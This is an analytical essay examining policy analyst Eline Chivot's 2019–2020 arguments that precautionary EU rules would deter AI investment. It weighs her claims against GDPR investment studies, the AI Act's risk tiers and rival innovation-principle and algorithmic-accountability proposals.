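# Eline Chivot's arguments against the precautionary principle in EU technology regulation

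## Who Eline Chivot is and what the precautionary principle says

Eline Chivot is a Brussels policy analyst who argued in 2019 and 2020 that the European Union was approaching artificial intelligence too cautiously. She thought the rules then taking shape would deter companies from investing in AI or using it. In *Response to the European Commission’s Consultation on the White Paper*, Chivot (2020) wrote that the European Commission, which drafts EU law, "unwisely embraces the precautionary principle". In its usual form, the principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious possible harm is no reason to delay protective measures.

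### The analyst and her think tank

Chivot was then a senior policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a non-profit think tank on data, technology and public policy, and led its Brussels office. According to the European Leadership Network's short biography, *Eline Chivot*, she had earlier worked on defence, security and economic policy at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. She then managed relations with the digital technology industry at DigitalEurope, one of Brussels' largest trade associations. She holds master's degrees from Sciences Po Lille and the University of Lille.

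ITIF's staff profile, *Eline Chivot*, lists her as a former analyst and shows events she took part in for the Center from April 2019 to December 2020. Besides AI, she wrote in 2020 about Airbnb, gig work, 5G networks and data transfers to the United Kingdom, and more than once argued in that work, as she did about AI, that European rules were making Europe less competitive. By 2023 she was advising the European People's Party, the centre-right party in EU politics, on digital policy, according to her speaker biography for the security forum GLOBSEC. A more recent biography, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Eline Chivot*, lists her at the European Commission, which she had criticised for two years.

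The Center is an affiliate of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank founded in 2006 that describes itself as nonpartisan. When ITIF (2015) announced the Center's Brussels programme, it said the purpose was to promote policies that "maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation". Daniel Castro, an ITIF vice president, was the Center's director then and still held the post when the Center announced Chivot's appointment in *Center for Data Innovation Welcomes Eline Chivot to Lead Brussels Office*, by Chivot and Castro.

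In October 2019, the magazine Fortune raised the question of who paid for this work. Meyer (2019), in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here’s What the Future May Hold*, quoted Chivot's attack on the recommendations of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory group, and noted in the same sentence that the Center "does not disclose its funding". He added that ITIF had taken money from companies such as Google and IBM. ITIF now publishes a list, *Our Supporters*, of donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, along with drug makers, telecoms companies and a few family foundations. The list gives no amounts, includes one anonymous donor and does not separate money for the Center from money for ITIF as a whole. It also doesn't show who was paying in 2019, because it covers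 only the past fiscal year. Still, several of these donors sell AI in Europe and would bear the cost of the rules Chivot opposed. That is a good reason to check her factual claims against independent evidence, but it doesn't show that they are false.

Most of her writing on AI appeared on the websites of the Center and ITIF, as press statements and consultation responses. She also co-wrote an op-ed for Euronews. She told Fortune that trying to beat the competition on ethics "rather than on value and accuracy is a losing strategy" (reproduced in ITIF, 2019). In December 2019 she told Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, that ethical discussions "shouldn't sidetrack us from the competitiveness discussion", a remark ITIF also reproduced. Two of her colleagues, Castro and McLaughlin (2019), wrote ITIF's long case against precaution in AI, *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress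 in Artificial Intelligence*. Their definition of the principle differs a good deal from the one in EU documents.

### What the principle requires

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. The UN General Assembly first recognised it internationally in 1982, in the World Charter for Nature, and governments gave it its best-known wording at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures.

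Principle 15 is a modest rule that removes one excuse for delay, the lack of full scientific certainty. It applies only when the threat is serious and the measures are cost-effective, and it does not specify what a government should do or who has to prove what.

The EU treaties include the precautionary principle but don't define it. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which was Article 174 in an earlier treaty, makes it a basis of environmental policy. In 1999 the national governments, meeting in the Council, asked the European Commission for guidelines on using the principle. The Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which remains the fullest official account of what the EU means by the term. The Commission held that the principle also applies to human, animal and plant health. It did not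 mention privacy or discrimination, two of the concerns that later drove the EU's work on AI.

Under the communication, officials begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and identifies where the uncertainty lies. They may invoke the principle only if that evaluation has identified potentially dangerous effects and cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Suspicion alone is not enough, but the evidence need not be numerical. The Commission cited a World Trade Organization case on growth hormones, in which the appeal body rejected the view that a risk assessment must be quantitative. Politicians, not scientists, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may do nothing, or they may take measures ranging from a recommendation or a research project to binding law.

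Any measure they take has to meet several conditions:

- It must be proportional to the level of protection the EU has chosen. A total ban may not always meet this condition, although the Commission accepted that a ban is sometimes the only possible response.
- Officials must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. They may count more than money, including whether the public will accept an option, and EU case law puts the protection of health ahead of economic considerations.
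- Officials must review the measure as the science develops. It may stay in place for as long as the evidence remains incomplete and the risk too high to impose on society, so its life depends on the state of knowledge and has no fixed end date.
- It must treat comparable situations alike and match what the EU already does in similar areas. The Commission wanted this partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism.

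The communication is more careful about the burden of proof than its critics tend to acknowledge. The EU requires approval before sale for some products, and treats them as dangerous until the manufacturer has done the scientific work to show otherwise. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, gives medicines, pesticides and food additives as examples. For other products, consumers or public authorities usually have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission allowed that a particular precautionary measure might shift the burden to the producer, but added that "this cannot be made a general rule".

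Castro and McLaughlin define the principle as a general rule that if an innovation "may carry a risk" of harming the public or the environment, those who propose it must prove that it will not. If they fail, governments should limit its use until someone proves it safe. This definition does not require the possible harm to be serious, nor does it require a prior scientific evaluation, a weighing of costs or a review. It is a fair enough description of how the EU treats a new pesticide, but it is wrong as a description of Principle 15.

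The two definitions correspond to weak and strong precaution. The weak form permits action under uncertainty and weighs costs, while the strong form restricts a technology until its proponents show that it is safe. For example, a few studies might suggest that software for ranking job applicants marks down women, while nobody can yet tell how often or why. Under weak precaution, a regulator may order the vendor to test for bias now if the order is worth its cost, and should revisit the matter when better studies arrive. Under strong precaution, the vendor may not sell the software until it has shown that the software does not discriminate. If the science is too immature for anyone to show that, uncertainty alone keeps the product off the market.

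Much of the case against precaution depends on which form of the principle is meant. The objection that no one can prove a negative is powerful against the strong form but barely applies to the weak one. Weak precaution still has drawbacks, because testing takes money and time, and a measure that lasts until the science is settled may last for decades.

Castro and McLaughlin accept even the strong form for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic, but object to its spread to technologies whose risks they consider modest. They also use the label more broadly than their definition allows. They sort the AI policies they dislike into outright bans, requirements for government permission, and a remaining group that makes AI "jump through unnecessary and costly hoops" before anyone can use it. Permission requirements fit their definition, but policies in the last group may not, because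 a company can face heavy paperwork without having to prove that its product is safe. Readers of ITIF's work therefore have to check whether "precautionary principle" means a reversed burden of proof or simply a rule that the writer thinks too expensive.

### From the robotics resolution to the AI Act

Both critics and the European Parliament have used the phrase. In 2017 the Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics under which research and commercialisation "should be conducted in accordance with the precautionary principle", as quoted by Castro and McLaughlin. Such resolutions are not binding, but this one shows that some EU politicians wanted the principle to apply to AI.

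In June 2020, Chivot responded to a more detailed text, the AI White Paper, which the European Commission had published on 19 February 2020. The paper set out policy options ahead of any draft law. One half covered investment, skills and research. The other outlined a regulatory framework whose new mandatory requirements would, in principle, apply only to high-risk AI.

To count as high-risk, an application generally had to meet two criteria. It had to operate in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and its use within that sector also had to be risky. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment scheduling system, which would not count as high-risk, even though healthcare is a risky sector, because a scheduling fault does not normally endanger anyone. As exceptions, AI for recruitment and remote biometric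 identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would always be high-risk, whatever the sector.

High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission also wanted a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the legal requirements. It could involve testing, inspection or certification, and assessors might examine the algorithm and its data. Systems that kept learning in use might need repeated assessments, and those that failed because of their training data might need retraining. For all other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label, as Wahl (2020) noted in *Commission*, a summary for the legal journal eucrim.

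The Center understandably saw this as strong precaution, since a product that has to pass a check before it can reach the market is, in one sense, guilty until proven innocent. But the check measures a system against a list of requirements, which is less than proof that it will do no harm, and most AI would never face it. Chivot responded the same day in *EU Should Be Building Connections, Not Walls* (2020), saying that the EU had "chosen the right goal but the wrong tactics".

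The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final version in July 2024. The Act still regulates by risk but drops the White Paper's two-part test. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and sets no new rules for systems with minimal or no risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers, as in robot-assisted surgery, or because its use is on a list that includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit. Lawmakers also added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, which the White Paper did not cover.

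The Act takes effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed some of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the delay was partly due to missing technical standards. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it complies with the Act. But the standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026.

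| Part of the AI Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Most remaining rules | August 2026 |
| Ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

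The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against reading the change as a general pause, and as the table shows, the first eight bans and the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2025. But the high-risk requirements, which descend most directly from what Chivot attacked in 2020, do not apply yet, so nobody can observe their effect on investment. For now, any test of her prediction has to rely on how companies behave in anticipation of the rules, or on older EU laws.

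## The argument that precaution deters AI investment and adoption

Chivot spread her case across short texts from February 2019 to October 2020, two of which she wrote with Castro. She argued that checks before sale make AI slower and more expensive to bring to market, so companies launch elsewhere, and that special rules make buyers wary of it. She thought these rules achieve little because existing law already covers most of the harms. She also argued that if Europe falls behind in AI, it will have little say over the values that guide the technology.

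### Fewer sellers and fewer buyers

The argument is most concrete on cost. In *How the EU Should Revise its AI White Paper*, published on 1 February 2020, before the White Paper came out, Castro and Chivot raised three objections to early drafts. They opposed classing whole sectors as high-risk, because even the public sector uses plenty of harmless AI, such as chatbots that answer common questions. They opposed requiring companies to train AI on data that met EU standards, because companies would have less data to use and might have to retrain systems that already worked elsewhere. They also opposed conformity assessments for a broad set of products, because these would take time and money and might force companies to disclose proprietary data or other intellectual property. Some companies, they argued, would then skip Europe for "more friendly markets".

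The White Paper appeared eighteen days later. It kept the assessments but partly addressed the objection about sectors, because its test also covered how a system would operate within its sector.

The reasoning about cost is sound but incomplete. A company weighs the revenue it expects in Europe against the price of the assessment, the income it loses while waiting and the risk to its secrets. Rules change the decision only for products near the margin, and a company that expects to earn billions in Europe will usually accept the assessment. Small firms are more exposed, since much of the cost is the same however little they sell. Castro and Chivot did not estimate how many products are near that margin.

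In *Germany Wants EU to Double Down on Idea*, which she wrote alone in October 2020, Chivot extended the argument to buyers. She argued that extra rules signal that AI "should be viewed with suspicion", which limits demand, and that the assessments slow companies down, which limits supply. Together, these effects would certainly reduce AI use, but the price could rise or fall, because scarcer supply raises it and weaker demand lowers it. Chivot expected consumers to pay more, so she must have thought the effect on supply was larger. She offered no evidence that the rules would reduce demand. They could even increase it, if a hospital is more willing to buy a diagnostic tool that someone has checked.

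She had worried about AI buyers a year earlier, when Germany's Data Ethics Commission called for economy-wide rules on AI. In *German Recommendations for AI Regulation Will Have a Chilling Effect*, Chivot (2019) said the message to businesses was that they would adopt AI "at their own peril". She said the GDPR already burdened these businesses and another layer of rules would deter them. She issued the statement on the day the recommendations came out, so it was a prediction.

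### The dating app and the credit score

Her best example, in the October 2020 article, concerns Germany, which then held the presidency of the EU Council and wanted tougher rules for AI in every sector, including for uses that posed no significant risk. Chivot replied that it made no sense to scrutinize a dating app as closely as a credit-scoring tool.

Suppose a credit-scoring tool and a dating app both have to pass an assessment. If the credit-scoring tool wrongly marks down some applicants, they can be denied a mortgage and may never learn why, so finding the fault before a bank starts using the tool is valuable. If the dating app makes bad suggestions, its users have a dull evening and can delete it. Both developers pay for the assessment and wait for the result, but the public benefits much less from checking the dating app. Chivot also pointed out that many AI products already on sale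 would have to come off the market until they had been assessed.

Dating apps can do harm, but the case of Grindr rather supports Chivot's argument, because an existing law dealt with it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports that regulators fined the app $7 million under the GDPR.

The example is an argument against treating all AI alike, which was Germany's idea, not the Commission's. A dating app would have escaped assessment under the White Paper's test, and the AI Act lists credit assessment as high-risk but not dating. By contrasting the two, Chivot also implied that credit scoring deserves closer scrutiny. Yet in the same article she called even the Commission's narrower assessments "unnecessary and problematic", a claim the dating app example doesn't support.

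### The laws already in force

To support that larger claim, Chivot pointed out in her statement on the day of the White Paper that the Commission itself acknowledged an extensive body of product safety and liability law that applied to AI. She said calls for more rested on "unjustified fears". Earlier that month, she and Castro had written that existing laws, including the GDPR, were probably enough to address any new consumer concerns.

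The Commission disagreed, holding that the laws on consumer protection, product safety and liability did not adequately cover the harms AI might cause. In 2020 it published a roadmap with four options for legislation. Chivot commented on each option that September in *Response to the European Commission’s Roadmap on Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

Chivot's reliance on the GDPR is a little awkward. Her September 2019 piece, *How the Next European Commission Should Tackle AI*, had asked the EU to modify that law because of its effect on business, especially startups. She could consistently believe that the law protects people and costs businesses too much. But if the EU had loosened the GDPR as she wished, existing law would have covered fewer of the harms, and the case for a new AI law would have been stronger.

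A second difficulty is that Chivot's argument depends on new rules being both largely redundant and very expensive. If existing law does cover most harms, a company that obeys it has already done much of what an assessor would ask for, such as securing its data and checking that it does not discriminate. The new rules would then add mainly paperwork and waiting. The more harms existing law covers, the less new rules would achieve and the less they would cost. Rules can still be both redundant and expensive, and duplicate paperwork is a real complaint, but Chivot would have to show this case by case.

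In her June 2020 consultation response, Chivot objected to the precautionary principle and accused the Commission of imposing unrealistic requirements and focusing too narrowly on trustworthy and ethical AI. In a passage that Ambur (2020) copied to a web-standards mailing list, the Center wanted new regulation only for high-risk uses with "clear evidence of consumer harm". This position rejects both weak and strong precaution, since it treats doubt about a harm as enough reason to delay regulation.

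ITIF's *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020), filed separately two days before Chivot's submission and with no named author, makes a more practical objection than any in her texts. ITIF noted that the EU had too few technical standards and too few bodies able to do the testing when it tightened its rules on medical devices, and expected the same shortages for AI. ITIF was right about standards, whose late arrival is one reason the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

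### Whether a lagging Europe can shape values

The oldest part of the argument is political. In a December 2018 report, the Commission's Joint Research Centre played down the need to win a race with China and the United States, and put values and ethics first. Chivot and Castro called this naive in a February 2019 op-ed for Euronews, *The EU’s “softball” approach to Artificial Intelligence will lose to China’s “hardball”*. They argued that even if Europe cared most about ethics, it would struggle to shape the ethics of a technology that others were developing and using. Europe would not win, they wrote, "by philosophizing on the sidelines or applying the precautionary principle to AI".

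The GDPR is a counterexample. Europe did not lead in the online services that the law governs, yet Janßen and colleagues noted that the United States, Japan and Australia had adopted or were considering similar legislation. ITIF itself warned in its submission that other countries might copy the EU's assessments for AI, which implies that the EU has influence abroad. A large market can export its rules because companies want to sell there. It has less influence over choices that no rule covers, such as what developers train a chatbot to treat as a good answer, and Chivot and Castro have a point about those.

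### An investment gap that came before the rules

To show that Europe was behind, Chivot and Castro cited estimates by the McKinsey Global Institute of private investment in AI in 2016:

| Region | Private AI investment, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Europe | €2.6 to 3.5 billion |
| Asia | €7 to 11 billion |
| North America | €13 to 20 billion |

In 2016, North America was investing roughly four to eight times as much in AI as Europe. But the GDPR did not apply until May 2018, and the EU had no AI law then, so the figures cannot show that either caused the gap. Investors might have reacted early to the GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016, but *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, found much smaller effects on investment between adoption and application than afterwards.

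According to the op-ed, Europe had 769 AI startups to China's 383, so founders were starting AI companies in Europe. These numbers suggest that a lack of money to grow those companies, more than regulation, held Europe back.

### What the GDPR did to venture investment

The GDPR is the best available test of Chivot's prediction, though an imperfect one. It doesn't require most companies to get approval before they sell a product, so it isn't precautionary in the strong sense. But it did add costs and legal uncertainty, two of the things she thought would drive companies away.

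Chivot used this evidence herself in June 2019, in *What the Evidence Shows About the Impact of the GDPR*, where she listed eight findings under the heading that the law hurts European startups. All eight came from work by Jia, Jin and Wagman that was still in draft. They compared the change in venture deals in the EU after May 2018 with the change in the United States over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the American trend to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law.

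INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises the published results. Using data from January 2014 to April 2019, the economists found 26.1% fewer monthly deals in EU ventures relative to American ones. The relative fall was about 31% for ventures that depended heavily on data, and it was larger in the first six months than in the next six. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so the estimate does not depend only on American conditions.

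Chivot's review gives the same 26.1% figure but leaves out the words "relative to the United States", stating only that EU deals decreased by that much. This is a serious omission. If American deals had grown by a fifth, for example, a relative fall of 26.1% would mean that European deals had dropped by only about 11%.

The review also found that ventures using little data saw 15.5% fewer deals, which should have made her more cautious. Perhaps the GDPR affected these ventures too, since almost every company holds some personal data. Or perhaps something else was hurting European ventures at the same time, in which case the GDPR accounts for only part of the fall. The steeper drop among data-heavy ventures is still good evidence that the law had some effect.

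In a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to US deals, and the sums invested by 13%. For deals led by EU investors, the estimated falls were 13% and 4.5%, neither statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by European investors. This pattern is consistent with the GDPR being hardest on distant investors, who could not easily judge whether a startup complied. ITIF (2025) cited the paper that September as evidence of the GDPR's cost. It is fair evidence, but NBER, which issued the paper, adds in its summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), that the American retreat eased over time as the market partly adapted.

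### The missing apps

The findings on apps are more striking, but the evidence for them is much less reliable. Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the arrival of new ones fell by 47.2%.

Their model is close to Chivot's reasoning about supply. A developer forecasts an app's revenue, with some error, and builds the app if the forecast exceeds the development cost. The GDPR raises that cost and reduces revenue, so developers build fewer apps. Because they cannot reliably forecast which apps will become popular, some of the apps they drop would have been hits. In the data, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that the regulation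 did not only weed out products nobody would miss. The economists put the long-run loss at 32% of consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay. They did not subtract any gain in privacy, although apps became less intrusive, partly continuing an earlier trend.

Two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, doubted that the GDPR was the main cause. On a University of Oxford (2022) website, they point out that the economists had no control group and had overlooked Google's mass removal of apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and in 2018 it began removing outdated ones on a large scale for the first time. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day, more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no comparable drop.

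The comparison with Apple is hard to dismiss because the GDPR applied to both stores. Janßen and colleagues conceded that the law's worldwide reach made it difficult to find apps it did not affect. Their headline figure of a third therefore probably greatly overstates the GDPR's effect.

Their survey of 650 German app developers is stronger evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed, a decision that Google's purge cannot explain. The survey may understate the effect because it reached only developers who were still in business. Kollnig and Binns accepted that the GDPR might have made some apps unviable.

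### Early signs from the AI Act

There is nothing comparable for the AI Act because its high-risk rules do not apply yet, but researchers can count the companies that will face them. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, funded by Bavaria's digital ministry, classified 628 German AI startups by the riskiest use of their products and concluded that more of them were high-risk than people commonly assume. This gives some support to Chivot's worry about small firms, but it measures only exposure to the rules, and a startup that has to comply may still launch.

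Meyers (2025) wrote in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* that some larger technology firms appear to have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. He also expected most AI applications to count as low-risk and face very few obligations.

Adoption was low. Meyers cited Eurostat figures from January 2025, in which 13.48% of European firms reported using AI. This number has the same weakness as the 2016 investment figures, because Eurostat released it before any part of the AI Act applied. The Act could have deterred firms only if they were anticipating it.

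### Capital and the single market

Europe's shortage of venture capital is much larger than any effect economists have found for the GDPR. Over the past decade, according to Jia and colleagues, venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. EU funds raised about $794 billion less than American funds over that time, or roughly $70 billion a year.

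The NBER summary puts the loss of American investment after the GDPR at about $1.6 billion a year, or around 2% of that annual shortfall. Chivot's review cites a larger estimate from the 2019 draft, $14.1 million a month for each member state. Across the 28 countries then in the EU, that is nearly $5 billion a year, or about 7%. The comparison is crude because the money a fund raises differs from the money startups receive in a given year. Still, to explain most of the gap, the GDPR's damage would have to be many times larger than these economists found.

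Meyers cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2024 article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* for the broader argument that factors other than regulation matter much more to Europe's weak growth. According to Jia and colleagues, Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness attributed blame to both the thin market for venture capital and the regulatory burden on young technology companies.

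Chivot accepted part of the rival explanation. In her September 2019 article, her first priority was completing the EU's digital single market, because American companies can grow in one large home market while Europe's remains fragmented. EU regulation might help here, since one European law can replace differing national laws. The GDPR was supposed to do that, but Meyers notes that authorities in different member states, and sometimes within the same one, have interpreted it differently.

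Judith Arnal, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, points out that the United Kingdom and the EU have broadly the same data protection law. Yet they handled a dispute over Meta's AI training differently. The British authorities quickly decided that Meta could train its generative AI on its users' public data, while the EU board that coordinates national regulators took months to issue an opinion. Arnal concludes that the EU's implementation of the GDPR, rather than the law itself, is holding back innovation. Chivot was right, then, that legal uncertainty can keep AI out of Europe, but in this case a quicker and more uniform decision would have removed much of the uncertainty without changing the rules.

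## The alternatives: an innovation principle, accountability and rules for conduct

Chivot supported some regulation of AI. In her June 2020 response to the AI White Paper, she asked the Commission for "a proportionate approach based on the innovation principle". With Castro, she also endorsed a scheme for penalising organisations that use algorithms carelessly, and argued that lawmakers should regulate activities such as hiring, whatever tools a company uses. Her colleagues had worked out most of the detail.

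### Two innovation principles

Castro and McLaughlin set out ITIF's version of the innovation principle in 2019. They argue that the great majority of innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should allow new technology by default and justify each restriction case by case. Officials should first ask whether market forces, existing law and tort law, under which injured people can sue for damages, will deal with a possible harm. They should add a rule only if they reasonably expect these to fall short and the harm would be more than minor. For example, Castro and McLaughlin accept safety rules for self-driving cars but oppose restricting the cars to protect drivers' jobs.

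The EU has had its own innovation principle since 2016. Ayesha Bhatti quotes it in *Wake up, Europe. It’s Time to Get Serious About Innovation*, an article for the Center. Under the principle, the EU should make, apply and assess policy with a view to "encouraging innovations that help realise the EU's environmental, social and economic objectives".

According to the European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation*, officials planning a law must consider whether it could affect innovation. If it could, they ask about the effects in the public consultation and study them in the impact assessment, following Tool 22 of the Commission's rulebook. They also look for ways to keep the law flexible, such as an expiry date or a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a product in real conditions under a regulator's supervision. Once the law is in force, officials can check whether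 it has held innovation back.

ITIF's innovation principle sets a test that a rule must pass before a government adopts it. The EU's version requires officials to study a rule's effect on innovation, but leaves them free to regulate anyway. It also favours only innovations that serve the EU's objectives, while ITIF presumes in favour of nearly all innovations.

The AI Act shows how much the difference between the two principles matters. Under its own innovation principle, the Commission can require checks before sale if it also studies the Act's effect on companies and provides for sandboxes, as the Act does. ITIF's principle would have required the Commission to show, for each use of AI, that existing law and market forces were not enough. When Chivot asked for an approach based on "the innovation principle", the EU had already had an innovation principle for four years, and it did not rule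 out the assessments she opposed. She presumably meant something closer to ITIF's.

### Where the EU's version came from

In late 2018, campaigners fought a plan to mention the innovation principle in the law for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament promised to resist it in *The innovation principle is a regulatory trojan horse from the industry*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2018), which monitors lobbying in Brussels, claimed that industry had invented the principle to weaken protective laws and that it had no legal basis.

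The evidence for industry's role in promoting the innovation principle is good. Corporate Europe Observatory's *‘Innovation principle’*, which draws on documents the Commission released, traces the idea to the European Risk Forum, a lobby platform for chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel companies. POLITICO reported seeing emails and letters from a years-long campaign by mining, energy and agrochemical companies, in an article GMWatch reposted as *An industry-friendly approach to consumer protection*. Maguire (2016) reported in *Europe’s new innovation principle* that the EU's research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, promoted the idea at an industry conference in Brussels.

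Advocates of the innovation principle told POLITICO that it would not replace precaution. A joint declaration published by the French medical journal Prescrire (2019) replied that the innovation principle's industry supporters had already made clear that they opposed the precautionary principle. Those supporters seem to have gained little, since Bhatti, who wants a stronger innovation principle, concluded that the existing one had "played no meaningful role" in improving EU regulation.

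This history also has little bearing on ITIF's version. Castro and McLaughlin modelled it on how the US government treated the early internet, and cited the American writer Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation*. Their argument depends on whether most innovations are low-risk and whether officials can identify the exceptions in advance.

The charge about legal basis is mostly right. The EU treaties name the precautionary principle but no innovation principle. The German law professor Christian Calliess argued that lawyers could deduce one, because the treaties give the EU the aim of promoting scientific and technological advance and mention innovation in industrial policy. But a court cannot work out from that aim how to weigh innovation against health, and Calliess himself called the decision to foster innovation a political choice. Reins and Ala-Lahti (2025), in *Innovation, precaution,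 and sustainable development in EU environmental law*, found the principle in several policy documents and one non-binding text. Even Bhatti accepts the point, reporting that the EU's own 2019 evaluation found no legal anchor and no clear definition.

Almost a decade after the EU adopted the innovation principle, Bhatti wants to give it real legal force. She proposes a European Innovation Protection Board that could overrule other EU bodies, including the European Data Protection Board and the AI Office, when they give too little weight to innovation. This goes well beyond what Castro and McLaughlin asked for. The board would also face an immediate legal problem, because the EU treaties leave the supervision of data protection to independent authorities.

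The European Commission has recently used the innovation principle in milder ways. Its Life Sciences Strategy calls for applying the principle to help new products reach the market. The Commission has also promised a European Innovation Act with a standard legal definition of a regulatory sandbox.

### Penalties that depend on harm and care

An innovation principle leaves open what should happen when an algorithm does harm. For such cases the Center proposes algorithmic accountability, which Joshua New and Castro (2018) set out in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, published a few days before the GDPR began to apply. They would hold the operator responsible, which is the organisation that uses the algorithm. A company that screens job applicants with AI is an operator, but the developer who publishes the algorithm is not. They reason that a biased algorithm harms nobody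 until someone bases a decision on it.

The operator needs controls to verify that the algorithm works as intended and to find and correct harmful results.

For the first purpose, an operator can inspect the variables in a simple model, use an algorithm that outputs explanations for its decisions, or use confidence scores. If a bank's fraud detector flags a payment with only 80% confidence, for example, the bank can send the case to an employee instead of blocking the payment. The operator can also apply the same procedure to every case and study the results, which works even when nobody can explain an individual decision. For the second purpose, New and Castro suggest impact assessments, error analysis and tests for bias, both before and during use. Operators choose the methods that suit them.

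Regulators step in when an operator has broken an existing law and caused significant harm. They then work through three questions:

1. Did the operator have adequate controls to check that the algorithm worked as intended? If it had none, or applied them carelessly, the penalty goes up. Thorough controls suggest that it was neither negligent nor trying to do harm.
2. Could the operator find and correct harmful results? If not, it acted irresponsibly, and the penalty goes up again.
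3. If the operator did everything that anyone could reasonably expect, did the algorithm's harms outweigh its benefits? If they did not, the regulator may decide against any sanction.

New and Castro based the last step on a 1980 US Federal Trade Commission policy of not pursuing unfair business practices whose benefits exceeded their harms.

Castro and McLaughlin argued that companies should face little or no penalty when they cause no harm. They gave the example of a mother who sued Six Flags after staff scanned her son's thumbprint for a season pass. They thought the scan had injured nobody, but the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the state's biometric privacy law required no proof of actual harm. The disagreement is about whether taking someone's biometric data without proper consent is itself an injury, and a regime that counts only later damage assumes that it is not.

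Chivot and Castro endorsed the framework in the Center for Data Innovation's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), telling the experts drafting the EU's AI ethics guidelines that it was a "better alternative" to requiring transparency and explainability. In May 2019, they applied similar reasoning to privacy law in *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR To Remain Competitive*, asking for fines in proportion to the harm done and the company's culpability.

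The main objection is that penalties come too late for people the algorithm has already harmed. *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, a reply from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, praises the scheme as a guide to disciplining operators after an injury, but adds that regulators and industry should also think about good practice in advance. New and Castro answer that the scheme deters harm, because operators who know how regulators will judge them have a reason to install controls early.

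They did not rely on deterrence everywhere, and thought lawmakers could reasonably require open-source code for algorithms in criminal justice, and impact assessments before public agencies use algorithms in important decisions, such as who receives welfare benefits. A bank loses money when it turns away a good borrower, so it has a reason to fix its algorithm, whereas a parole system loses almost nothing when it wrongly keeps someone in prison. By this reasoning, hiring is a doubtful case, because an employer who rejects the best candidate rarely finds out, and loses little if the second-best is nearly as good.

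### Regulating the activity

In their February 2020 article on the coming White Paper, Castro and Chivot argued that the EU should usually regulate specific activities rather than AI systems. For example, they said companies should have to follow fair hiring practices "regardless of whether they use AI applications" in recruitment. That June, Chivot wrote alone about online platforms and similarly asked for policies "that focus on conduct", according to ITIF's summary. The Center continued to give lawmakers similar advice after she left. In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, published in February 2023, Castro proposed principles for writing and judging AI rules and complained that few people had considered what responsible regulation would involve.

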